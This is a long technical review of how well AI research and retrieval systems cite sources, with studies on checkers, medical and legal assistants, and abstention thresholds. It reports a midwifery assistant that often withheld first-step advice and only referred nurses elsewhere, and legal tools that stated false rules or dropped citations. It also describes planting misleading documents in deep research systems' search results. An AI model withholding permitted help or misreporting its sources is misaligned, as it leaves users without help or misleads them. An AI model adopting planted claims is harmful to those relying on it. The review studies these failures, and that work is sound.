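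Judges can disagree by much more than they did here. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic checkers on the same set of AI-written answers. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker. The team also tested the checkers on 208 claim-passage pairs that people had labeled.

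| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

The graded scores from AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa rank the labeled pairs about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Much of the difference between the three therefore comes from the score threshold each uses to flag a citation. But they also flagged different citations in the AI-written answers, with agreement of 0.27 to 0.30, so two checkers that each flagged 100 citations would have fewer than a third of them in common. A published rate of unsupported citations is hard to interpret unless the study names the checker.

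Goo and colleagues propose setting the cutoff with human labels. Suppose a developer has 99 citations that people marked as unsupported and wants to catch 90% of such citations. The developer sorts the 99 by the checker's score and flags any new citation that scores at or below the 90th-lowest. If new unsupported citations resemble the 99, each has at least a 90% chance of being caught. The method doesn't limit how many supported citations are also flagged. Sinha's similar cutoff flagged so many of them that it was useless on some datasets.

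A checker also needs the right text. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that checks the references in a scientific manuscript. The tool identified the sentences to check almost perfectly, and 93% of the papers it downloaded were the ones cited. But in one test, its search ranked the right passage in the top three only 69% of the time.

Commercial models often make inaccurate claims even when their links work and the cited pages are relevant. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with web search. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant. Factual accuracy was much lower, ranging from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5.

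The study's "factual accuracy" score measures only whether the cited page supports a claim, because the judge compares each claim only with that page. The scores may also be too low, because the study applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any comments the model added itself. For the relevance test, the study cut each page to 5,000 characters. If it did the same for the accuracy test, evidence further down the page would count as missing.

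The newest models still exaggerate how closely a source matches. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six systems the same papers and asked whether earlier research had already answered certain questions. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a paper was a near match. When the systems checked their own claims, they caught 21 of the 26 wrong ones but also rejected 3 of the 12 correct ones. A second check by the same model is therefore useful, though 38 claims is a small sample.

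### Do more citations go with lower accuracy?

Onweller and colleagues argue that models that cite more are less accurate, perhaps because they have to combine facts from too many sources. Their main evidence is a difference between companies. OpenAI's models cited the most and scored 39% to 59%, while Anthropic's scored 52% to 77%. But three of Anthropic's five models fell within OpenAI's range, so the difference comes mostly from Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The companies' models also differ in many ways besides how much they cite.

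*DeepResearch Bench* (2025) allows a better test because it gives both citation accuracy and the number of supported citations per report for 16 older systems. Dividing the number of supported citations by the accuracy gives the rough total number of citations per report. The correlation between that total and accuracy is about zero. The rank correlation, which reduces the influence of one extreme system, is about −0.35, but with only 16 systems that could easily be chance.

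Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research is the extreme case, with about 137 citations per report and a citation accuracy of 81.4%. Perplexity Deep Research had about 35 citations per report and an accuracy of 90.2%. Gemini's accuracy is only nine points lower, but its reports contain about 25 unsupported citations each, compared with about 3 in Perplexity's. They also contain more supported citations, about 111 compared with 31.

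Other comparisons are mixed. *ReportBench* (2025) found that Gemini's tool cited sources for more than three times as many statements as OpenAI's, but its statements matched their sources less closely. In *ResearcherBench* (2025), Gemini's tool also cited sources for more of its claims (59%, compared with 34% for OpenAI's), but the sources supported similar shares of the cited claims (86% for Gemini's and 84% for OpenAI's).

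Onweller and colleagues have stronger evidence about the amount of searching. They varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make for each report.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Because each model is compared with itself, differences between companies can't explain the decline. The rates for two calls may come from very few citations, since 11 supported claims out of 14 would give 78.6%. More searching may also lead a model to write about more obscure details, which are harder to get right. Still, the decline continues well beyond two calls, so a longer search doesn't necessarily make the citations more reliable.

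### Where do citation errors start?

A deep research system often consists of several agents. Some search and summarize pages, others write notes, and an orchestrator directs the work and usually assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three such systems by comparing each agent's output with its input.

Their method sorts errors into four types. An agent may write something its input doesn't support (a hallucination), rely on input that had no citation, drop the citation from its own output, or keep only some of the citations it needs. For each faulty sentence in the final report, the method first checks the agent that wrote it. If that agent made no error, the method then checks the agent that supplied the information, and so on until it finds an error or reaches the original document.

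| System | Report claims with adequate citations | Orchestrator's own error rate | Report errors traced to the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 92.5% | 100% |

In AI-Q, the note-writing agents made errors in 70.8% of their sampled sentences, but the method traced only 14.8% of the errors in the final reports to them. Many of their notes never reach the report. The method also stops at the first error it finds as it works back from the report, so if both a note-writer and the orchestrator made a mistake, it attributes the error only to the orchestrator. That probably makes the orchestrator look somewhat worse than it is.

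Most of the errors traced to AI-Q's orchestrator were missing or incomplete citations, and about 30% were hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs a much smaller model throughout, 95% of errors were hallucinations, often a made-up statistic attached to a real source. Readers can see that a claim without a citation hasn't been backed up, but a made-up statistic with a link looks well sourced.

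In some cases, a search agent invented a claim and the other agents passed it on accurately. Comparing the final report only with the agents' notes would not have revealed the error, so the report has to be checked against the original documents.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple fixes on AI-Q. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised the share of adequately cited claims from 64.5% to 69.6%. Replacing the notes with extracts from the original pages raised it to 69.7%. With 50 questions, each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

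### Did the model use the source?

A model can write an answer from memory and then look for a passage to cite. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. For a citation to be faithful in their sense, the cited document must support the claim and must also have influenced the model's answer. (This is stricter than faithfulness elsewhere in this field, which usually requires only support.)

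Their example is a question about the capital of Germany. One passage states that Berlin is the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that already knows the answer might cite either one because both contain the word "Berlin". If it cites the first, nobody can tell from the answer whether it used the passage. Some systems write the whole answer before searching for citations, so they cannot have used the cited passages to write it.

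To test for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues took a few words from an answer by Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They added those words to a passage that the model hadn't cited for that statement, then asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it came from an unrelated question, and in 57% when it was relevant.

The experiment measures how often a few added words attract a citation. It doesn't measure how often ordinary citations are made up afterwards, so it doesn't support the claim in the study's summary that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. The 57% also excludes cases where the model's new answer no longer contained the original words. When those are included, the model cited the altered passage in 273 of 702 cases, or 39%. Command R+ can also cite several passages for one statement, so it may have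 cited the altered passage alongside the right one.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a stricter version with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to give exactly one citation per sentence. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the team added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, even though the article about Ledger was still there.

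Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved in 145 of 1,123 cases, or 13%. On a fourth set, based on web pages, it moved in only 2.9%. Other teams had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents did no better. That makes sense, because that reward doesn't depend on which source the model cites.

Khan and Bhuyan point out that the passage does contain the claim once the words are added, so a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite it. They haven't checked by hand how often this alternative explains the result.

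For a reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true, it matters less whether the model used the cited source than whether the source supports the claim. If a reliable leaflet gives the right dose, an answer that matches it is right even if the model generated the answer from its training data and found the leaflet afterwards. But a model that searches for a passage to fit its answer may skip passages that contradict it. If a search returns one page that supports the claim and three that contradict it, the model can still produce a citation that passes the support test.

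### Is the source right, current and applicable?

A support check uses only a claim and a document, so it gives the same result for the nurse's old leaflet before and after the manufacturer lowers the dose. A more accurate check wouldn't help, because neither the claim nor the leaflet mentions the change.

An accurate source can also pass the check when it doesn't apply to the case. For example, an answer might cite the leaflet's section on adults but leave out the age group. A stricter check would also compare the source with the question, but it would have to identify which differences matter, and the models tested in *MisleadQA* often failed to recognize a passage about the wrong year or place.

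Sources can also be false, by mistake or because someone planted them. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, added misleading documents to the private search results of several deep research systems. An average of 54.7% of reports reached the false conclusion when one such document was added, compared with none when there were no such documents. A report that cites such a document accurately passes the existence and support tests, and also the use test, because the document changed the answer.

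Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all identified as misleading when asked to check them directly. Three of those models also ran the open-source systems in the test. The falsehoods were therefore detectable, but the research systems still adopted many of them. Telling the systems to verify evidence, or having another agent review the finished report, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The test didn't include more subtle errors, which the five models might have missed.

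Checking whether a source is true requires evidence from outside it. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, has its judge give two verdicts on each claim. One is based only on the sources the report cited for that claim, and the other can draw on all the available evidence. A claim can therefore fail the citation check even if other sources support it, or pass the check and still be judged false. This design is sensible, but it works only if the additional sources are independent, because ten websites that copied the same outdated leaflet provide no more evidence than the leaflet itself.

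Some parts of the truth test are easier to automate. A program can compare a document's date with that of the latest version, or look up a paper in a list of retractions. These checks work only if someone keeps the dates and lists current, and they can't catch an error that nobody has reported.

### How much does a passed check tell the reader?

A passed support check makes it more likely that the source supports the claim. How much more likely that makes the claim itself depends on the quality of the documents:

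P(true | pass) = s × t + (1 − s) × u

Here s is the chance that a citation that passed the check really supports its claim, t is the chance that a supported claim is true, and u is the chance that an unsupported claim is true. The formula assumes that the check's mistakes have nothing to do with whether the claim is true. The check can raise s but does not affect t.

Suppose 84% of citations support their claims (close to Jeong's main estimate) and 60% of unsupported claims are true anyway. The table uses the acceptance and rejection rates that Goo and colleagues measured for two checkers. The values of t and u are invented.

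| Check | Citations that pass | Claims that are true, good documents (t = 0.95) | Claims that are true, outdated documents (t = 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 89% | 68% |
| AttrScore-3B | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 94% | 70% |
| Perfect check | 84% | 95% | 70% |

A perfect citation check cuts the share of false claims from about 11% to 5% when the documents are good, but only from 32% to 30% when they are outdated. If the documents are so old that the model's unsupported claims are right more often than its supported ones, passing the check is evidence against a claim. The developer then has to fix the documents, for instance by deleting superseded versions, because a stricter citation check would only make the system repeat the outdated documents more accurately.

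## How have gates performed in medicine and law?

Two medical studies tested similarity scores as a way to decide which retrieved text to use, and both found the scores too weak to make a good gate. In law, researchers have measured how often commercial research tools are wrong, but they don't know what thresholds, if any, those tools use.

### A midwifery assistant in Zanzibar

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurses who provide midwifery care in Zanzibar. It runs entirely on an Android device because many clinics lack reliable internet. The device stores 63,650 passages from 87 clinical guideline documents. For each question, the system finds the three most similar passages and gives them to Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, which writes an answer with citations.

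Ren considered adding a gate that would drop the retrieved passages after a bad search and let the model answer from its training. To test whether similarity scores could support such a gate, Ren took 312 primary-care cases written by nurses in Kenya and had a large language model grade, from 0 to 6, the 20 or so passages most similar to each case.

Similarity had an AUROC of 0.72 for separating passages with some useful content (a grade of 3 or more) from the rest. A margin rule, based on the top passage's lead over the others, reached only 0.57.

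Under the stricter standard in the next table, a passage is good only if it was graded 5 or 6, for complete and specific content. About one passage in five met it. Precision is the share of kept passages that are good, and recall is the share of good passages that the cutoff keeps. The last two columns apply Ren's rates to 1,000 passages.

| Similarity cutoff | Passages kept | Precision | Recall | Good passages kept | Other passages kept |
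|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 200 | 800 |
| 0.50 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.90 | 182 | 518 |
| 0.55 | 36% | 0.35 | 0.63 | 124 | 236 |
| 0.60 | 11% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 45 | 65 |

Ren concludes that no cutoff is usable, because a loose one keeps mostly bad passages and a strict one discards three quarters of the good ones. That is a little too harsh for the loosest cutoff, which removes about a third of the bad passages and loses a tenth of the good ones. A developer might reasonably accept that trade if bad passages did serious damage and good ones helped a lot. In this system, though, passage quality hardly seemed to affect the answers.

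### Better passages, same answers

Ren measured answers by key-fact recall, the share of facts in an expert's answer that also appear in the model's answer. When a better embedding model replaced an older one, the share of useful passages among the three retrieved rose from 27% to 40%, but key-fact recall rose only from 0.125 to 0.126.

With Ren's final instructions for the model, key-fact recall was 0.279 with retrieved passages and 0.328 without them. Blocking every passage would therefore have improved the answers by this measure, without requiring a score. A gate has to outperform both never retrieving and always retrieving. Ren keeps retrieval because it lets a nurse check an answer against a cited guideline.

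Ren also directly tested whether the similarity score could predict when retrieval would help, using 300 questions and an earlier configuration with a different small model, Gemma 3n. The score's AUROC for separating questions where retrieval helped from those where it hurt was 0.50, the same as guessing. A perfect gate would have raised key-fact recall from 0.297 to 0.354.

Even that 5.7-point gain probably overstates what a real gate could achieve. A perfect gate picks the better of two answers to every question, and one answer will often be slightly better by luck, so part of the gain comes from differences that no score could predict.

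Passages can still matter a great deal for a single question. Ren asked about the same pregnant patient twice, once with "severe nausea" and once with "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical name for severe vomiting in pregnancy. The first search found a section on treatment, and the model named several suitable drugs. In the second search, the second-ranked result was an exercise for students to find out what the condition is and how to treat it. The model then advised "an antiemetic" without naming one. The exercise shows what similarity misses, since it's about the right condition but contains no medical advice.

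Ren suggests that a usable signal would have to come from the answering model, for example from its confidence or the agreement among its answers, but hasn't built such a signal.

### Why the margin rule failed

Ren's margin rule and the Magnitude Mirage study use different margins, so the rule's 0.57 does not necessarily contradict the study's finding that the score gap usually beat the top score. Ren's margin is the top passage's lead over the other passages sent to the model, while the score gap is its lead over a passage further down the list.

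Two invented searches show how much this can matter. One is about severe bleeding after birth, which several guidelines cover, and the other is about a topic they don't cover.

| Search | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 25 | Lead over the average of ranks 2 and 3 | Score gap to rank 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding after birth | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.015 | 0.17 |
| Topic not covered | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

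The score gap correctly favors the first search, but the narrow margin favors the second because three good passages in the first have similar scores. Ren's collection probably contains many such groups of passages, since it includes guidelines from several organizations on the same conditions.

The outcomes being predicted also differed. Holdcroft and colleagues predicted whether a search's top 25 passages included at least one relevant passage, while Ren predicted which passages were relevant. Each search has only one margin, so the margin can't separate relevant passages from irrelevant ones within the same search.

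So both results can be right. Ren's result also comes from a single collection and a single embedding model. A developer who wants to use a margin has to choose which margin, then test whether it predicts the outcome the gate is meant to predict.

### A measure that penalized long answers

Ren also measured how faithful different models were to their passages, and one estimate ranked the most faithful model last. The test gave each model good passages for 2,989 questions. A hallucination detector called Lynx flagged suspicious answers, and GPT-5 then sorted the flags into real hallucinations and false alarms. By this count, the large model Qwen3.5-397B with its best prompt hallucinated in 0.97% of its answers, the lowest rate among nine combinations of model and prompt.

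Lynx also misses some hallucinations, so Ren had GPT-5 check 50 of the answers Lynx had passed and applied the resulting miss rate to the rest. The estimate for the same model and prompt was then 96.0%, the highest of the nine. GPT-5 must have faulted about 48 of the 50 answers.

Ren blames the length of the answers. Qwen wrote the longest ones, and GPT-5 counted any clinical claim that wasn't in the three passages as unsupported, even if it was medically sound. On the Kenyan cases, Qwen with the same prompt had the highest key-fact recall of the nine (0.553) and the lowest rate of potentially harmful answers (4.2%). A gate that applied GPT-5's standard would have withheld nearly everything that system wrote.

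The low figure, 0.97%, may be wrong too. Ren's definition of a hallucination includes any clinical claim that the passages don't support, and no clinician has confirmed that Qwen's additions were sound. The figure also leaves out any hallucinations Lynx missed. By Ren's definition, the true rate could be far above 1%.

The same weakness affects all of Ren's results, because language models did the judging and clinicians haven't reviewed the cases. Ren compared the main judge with physicians on a different benchmark. When physicians marked a requirement as not met, the judge's verdict matched theirs only 67.9% of the time. Another model graded the passages for relevance, so the AUROC of 0.72 depends on its grades. A planned trial with nurses in Zanzibar didn't take place because funding came late, so nobody knows how the assistant would perform in a clinic. It also works only in English, while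 the people it's for mostly speak Swahili.

### X-rays that all look alike

In *MAM-AI*, similarity gave some indication of relevance, but *When Retrieval Hurts* found no sign that it predicted harm. For each new patient's chest X-ray, the system in the second study gives the drafting model the reports on the three most similar past X-rays. The study counted a draft as harmed if it contained a medical finding that was in a retrieved report but not in the radiologist's report for that patient.

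With ordinary retrieval, this happened in 76 of 100 drafts. Some overlap would occur by chance, so the study also compared the retrieved reports with drafts from a model that had never seen them. Only 18 of those drafts met the same definition.

The similarity between the new X-ray and its closest match ranged only from 0.860 to 0.979. A cutoff of 0.8, as in LangChain's sample code, would have let every case through. A higher cutoff wouldn't have helped. The rates of harm were 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%, going from the least similar quarter of cases to the most similar. Each quarter had 25 cases, so the first and last differ by a single draft.

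The study's more convincing explanation is that similarity between these images mostly reflects anatomy and how the X-ray was taken, and disease contributes little. Of the 28 X-rays with no labeled disease, 24 retrieved at least one report of something abnormal. The study gives the narrow range of scores as the likely cause, but a narrow range doesn't by itself ruin a ranking.

In 95% of the drafts, the model copied at least eight consecutive words from a retrieved report that weren't in the correct report. One copied phrase described another patient's large thyroid goiter. That phrase would pass a faithfulness check because it matches the retrieved text exactly.

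The study then simulated a gate that keeps a past report only if its diagnoses overlap with the new patient's. Overlap is the number of diagnoses the two patients share, divided by the number of distinct diagnoses they have between them. The figures are averages per X-ray.

| Rule | Reports kept | Unsupported findings in kept reports | Share of the patient's true findings in kept reports |
|---|---|---|---|
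| No gate | 3.00 | 2.18 | 60% |
| Most similar report only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 33% |
| Overlap of at least 0.2 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 60% |
| Overlap of at least 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 47% |

An overlap threshold of 0.2 removes 61% of the unsupported findings and keeps just as many of the true ones. So useful reports can in principle be separated from harmful ones, even though similarity doesn't separate them.

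However, the rule needs the new patient's correct diagnoses, which the system is supposed to help find. Choosing reports that agree with those diagnoses also reduces disagreement with them almost by definition. When the study used the model's own first draft instead, the kept reports contained only 16% of the true findings, because those drafts had missed 86% of them. The study proposes using a separate X-ray classifier but doesn't test this.

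They also state that gates based on embedding similarity "cannot work". That conclusion is too strong for a study that used 100 X-rays from only 27 patients, one embedding model, and drafts from one fairly old general-purpose model. Still, the results give a hospital good reason to test such a gate before trusting it.

### Commercial legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024, published in a law journal in 2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial tools that answer from legal databases. The questions included bar exam problems, points on which courts disagree, and questions with a false premise. Legal experts marked the answers by hand.

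A response counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. It counted as incomplete if it was a refusal or a correct answer with no citations. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
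| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

These results describe whole products, not their thresholds. Magesh and colleagues couldn't tell what similarity cutoff each tool used or how many passages it retrieved. They also deliberately chose difficult questions, so lawyers may see different error rates in everyday work.

In many of the errors, the tool cited a real case that didn't support its claim. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the Court had held. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the decision that had struck it down. Both citations would pass a check that the case exists. The Missouri answer might also pass a careless check that the case supports the claim, because the decision describes the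 law before rejecting it.

When Lexis+ AI was asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case called *Luther v. Locke*. Magesh and colleagues think its similarity search matched the judge's name to a plaintiff named William Luther in a document that often used the word "judge".

The tools list the documents they retrieve, so the team could also look for the likely causes of each hallucination, which could have more than one. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors were the most common cause for Westlaw's tool, contributing to 61% of its hallucinations, often after a search that seemed to have gone well. A gate on retrieval quality would have little chance of catching errors made after such a search.

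A filter may even have made some errors in Westlaw's tool harder to find. The tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it writes its answer first, then adds citations, leaving out any case that Westlaw has marked as no longer good law. If so, the filter keeps the false claim but removes the citation that could have alerted a reader to the error. It would be safer to remove the claim too.

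### Have the legal tools improved?

These companies have since released new products. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the tools change quickly, so each study describes the tools only as they were when tested.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three newer legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on 200 research questions from law firms. The legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy when they gave an answer, and ChatGPT scored 80%. Lawyers working without AI scored lower overall than all four.

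That looks much better than the earlier results, but the questions and marking were different, and neither Westlaw nor Lexis took part. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI let companies withdraw their products before publication, so the published scores are probably higher than those of the market as a whole.

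Some of the evidence on Westlaw's newer CoCounsel comes from a US federal appeals court. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel to draft two briefs. The briefs cited real authorities but attributed three invented quotations to them. They also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when it had upheld the sentence. The court removed the lawyer from the case, refused to pay him and referred him for possible discipline.

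Casetext, which created an earlier product called CoCounsel, had advertised controls that required it to answer from reliable sources "or not to answer at all". Such a control would be a gate, but *Farris* can't show whether the later product had one or, if it did, how the gate failed. The lawyer had also spent six hours adding to the first draft, though he accepted that AI had produced the errors. A simple program that searched the cited sources for the quoted words would have caught all three quotations, but catching the false account of the earlier case would have required understanding the decision.

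*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public list of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, of which 1,264 are from 2026. The list doesn't give an error rate for any tool, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. According to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), most of the reported incidents involved consumer chatbots rather than legal research platforms.

Trusting a vendor's promise can also do harm. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes a lawyer who defended their reliance on Lexis+ AI by quoting the company's "hallucination-free" claim. The lawyer was later fined $3,500. LexisNexis has since changed its claim to promise fewer hallucinations rather than none.

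### What refusals cost

Ask Practical Law AI failed to give a complete answer to 62% of the legal questions, yet nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. Lexis+ AI gave complete answers to more than twice as many questions, and a much smaller share of them were wrong. Ask Practical Law AI searches only a library of practice guides, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusing. Even so, a lawyer can't assume that a tool that often refuses is safe to rely on when it does answer.

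The tools in the Vals AI test refused much less often. Midpage, for example, couldn't find suitable documents for 8 of the 200 questions and failed for technical reasons on 3 more.

Ren's results give a more direct estimate of the downside of caution in medicine. With its original instructions, the midwifery assistant often told the nurse to see a doctor instead of giving any first steps. The new instructions were to give treatment advice first and then suggest a referral. The table converts Ren's rates into numbers of answers for the 312 Kenyan cases.

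| | Original instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that only sent the nurse elsewhere | 102 | 10 |
| Potentially harmful answers | 40 | 49 |
| Key-fact recall | 0.139 | 0.279 |

The new instructions produced 92 more answers with real advice and 9 more potentially harmful answers, and the increase in potentially harmful answers was small enough to be chance. If none of the referrals counted as harmful, 19% of the other answers were potentially harmful before the change and 16% after it. So the model had mostly been withholding help rather than refusing the questions it was most likely to get wrong.

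A shortage of material doesn't explain the refusals either. Ren found at least one relevant passage in the guidelines for 96.5% of the cases, leaving only about 11 without one. The assistant's users also can't always hand a case to someone else. A nurse treating a choking child needs the first steps immediately, even if the retrieval score is low.

None of these studies compares the same system with and without a retrieval gate in real use. Ren cites a study from Kenya in which an AI assistant reduced diagnostic and treatment errors across tens of thousands of patient visits. That's encouraging for AI assistance in clinics, but the study tested the assistant as a whole, so we can't tell from it what a gate would add. A trial of a gate would have to count both the errors it prevented and the questions it blocked, and follow what happened to the patients those blocked questions were about.

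Someone also has to decide what the system should tell a nurse when it declines to answer. Ren argues that clinicians need to settle this before anyone builds the gate, because the answer depends on which decisions a nurse may make alone and which need a doctor.

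## How should a gate be tuned and tested?

A developer should first decide how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing one, then use labeled questions to find out whether the score is good enough to act on.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and declining counts 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

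p − c(1 − p)

points. This is more than zero, and therefore better than declining, when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, c is 1 and the system should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If the harm is nine times the good, the system should answer only when p is above 0.9. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) traces this kind of threshold back to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970.

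Scoring a declined question as zero is also an assumption. A nurse treating a choking child is worse off if the system declines to answer. If declining loses d points, the threshold becomes (c − d) / (1 + c), so with c = 9 and d = 1 it falls from 0.9 to 0.8. One product may need several thresholds, because a wrong dose can do more harm than a wrong visiting hour.

Most benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". Retrieval doesn't remove that incentive, since a model can still gain by guessing when the search fails. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose that benchmark questions include an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. (They give a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

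But models don't reliably follow the rule when told about it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2025 penalties of up to 100 points per mistake, and the models hardly declined more often. The researchers then applied the rule outside the model, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. All ten averages were still below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. The stated confidence was far too high. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had an expected calibration error of 0.50.

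*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a threshold in the instructions changes how often a model declines, but not precisely. When the model was 80% confident, it was equally likely to answer or decline at a threshold of about 67%, rather than the expected 80%. It's safer to have a program compare the confidence with the threshold.

### Why a raw cosine doesn't work

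The cost rule works only with a calibrated probability. If the answers that a system scores at 0.9 are right only 75% of the time and c is 9, they lose an average of 1.5 points each. A raw cosine isn't a probability, so the rule doesn't apply to it.

A developer can use labeled questions from the product's own domain to fit an increasing curve that maps the score to the share of final answers that are right. The developer can also try many cutoffs on those questions, without fitting a curve, and keep the one that earns the most points. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) chose its thresholds this way, with penalties of 1 and 2 points for a wrong answer.

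Neither method can fix a score that barely separates right answers from wrong ones, like the top retrieval score in Holdcroft and colleagues' test on *BRIGHT*. A calibrated probability based on that score would be close to 0.64, the overall share of right answers, for nearly every question. The gate would then answer almost everything with c = 1 and decline almost everything with c = 9.

### Reading a risk-coverage curve

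A risk-coverage curve shows, for every possible threshold, the share of questions answered (coverage) and the share of those answers that are wrong (risk, which is 1 minus selective accuracy).

*Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports full results for a system called SABER. SABER has a language model answer each question twice, once from memory and once from a retrieved passage. Two small predictors use the model's internal activations to estimate the chance that each answer is right. SABER gives the answer with the higher estimate, or declines to answer if both are below the threshold. The test had nearly 7,000 questions, many with passages altered to support a wrong answer.

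The first three columns below are the published results for Llama 3.1 8B. The others follow from them and are per 1,000 questions.

| Threshold | Coverage | Risk | Right answers | Wrong answers | Points, c = 1 | Points, c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84.0% | 27.1% | 612 | 228 | 385 | −1,436 |
| 0.30 | 74.3% | 21.0% | 587 | 156 | 431 | −817 |
| 0.50 | 65.1% | 16.3% | 545 | 106 | 439 | −410 |
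| 0.70 | 57.0% | 12.7% | 498 | 72 | 425 | −154 |
| 0.90 | 46.9% | 9.1% | 426 | 43 | 384 | 42 |
| 0.95 | 41.2% | 7.8% | 380 | 32 | 348 | 91 |

Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.30 withholds 97 more answers, about 72 of them wrong. Withholding 97 answers at random would have caught only about 26 wrong ones. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 withholds 57 more answers, but only about 11 of them are wrong, so the change is worthwhile only if preventing a wrong answer is more than about four times as valuable as giving a right one.

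With c = 1, the best threshold in the table is 0.50, as the cost rule predicts. With c = 9, the rule gives 0.90, but 0.95 does better because SABER is overconfident at the top of its range. Of the 57 answers with estimates between 0.90 and 0.95, only about 81% were right. This may be because SABER always uses the higher of two estimates, which is more likely to be an overestimate.

SABER also made fewer errors than plain RAG told to say "I don't know" when unsure. Plain RAG answered 72.9% of the questions and got 36.4% of those wrong. At nearly the same coverage, SABER got 19.9% wrong. Some of that gain comes from choosing between two answers, not from declining to answer.

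A stricter threshold can also lower accuracy. In *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) built a system that decides whether passages support or refute a claim. When they used a weak scoring model and required a larger gap between the support and refute scores, accuracy on the claims the system still decided fell from 51.6% to 36.3%. The weak model was often wrong when the gap was largest.

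### Conformal calibration, step by step

Split conformal calibration is a way to choose a cutoff with a guarantee. Jenkins and Cardei use it to select a set of passages for a person to inspect. The following steps give a 90% guarantee that the set includes at least one passage that supports the claim.

1. Collect labeled claims that weren't used to train the scoring model, each with at least one supporting passage among those retrieved. Nineteen will do for the example.
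2. For each claim, write down the score of its best-scoring supporting passage.
3. Sort the 19 scores from highest to lowest and use the 18th as the cutoff. In general, with n claims and an allowed miss rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18.
4. For a new claim, keep every passage that scores at or above the cutoff.

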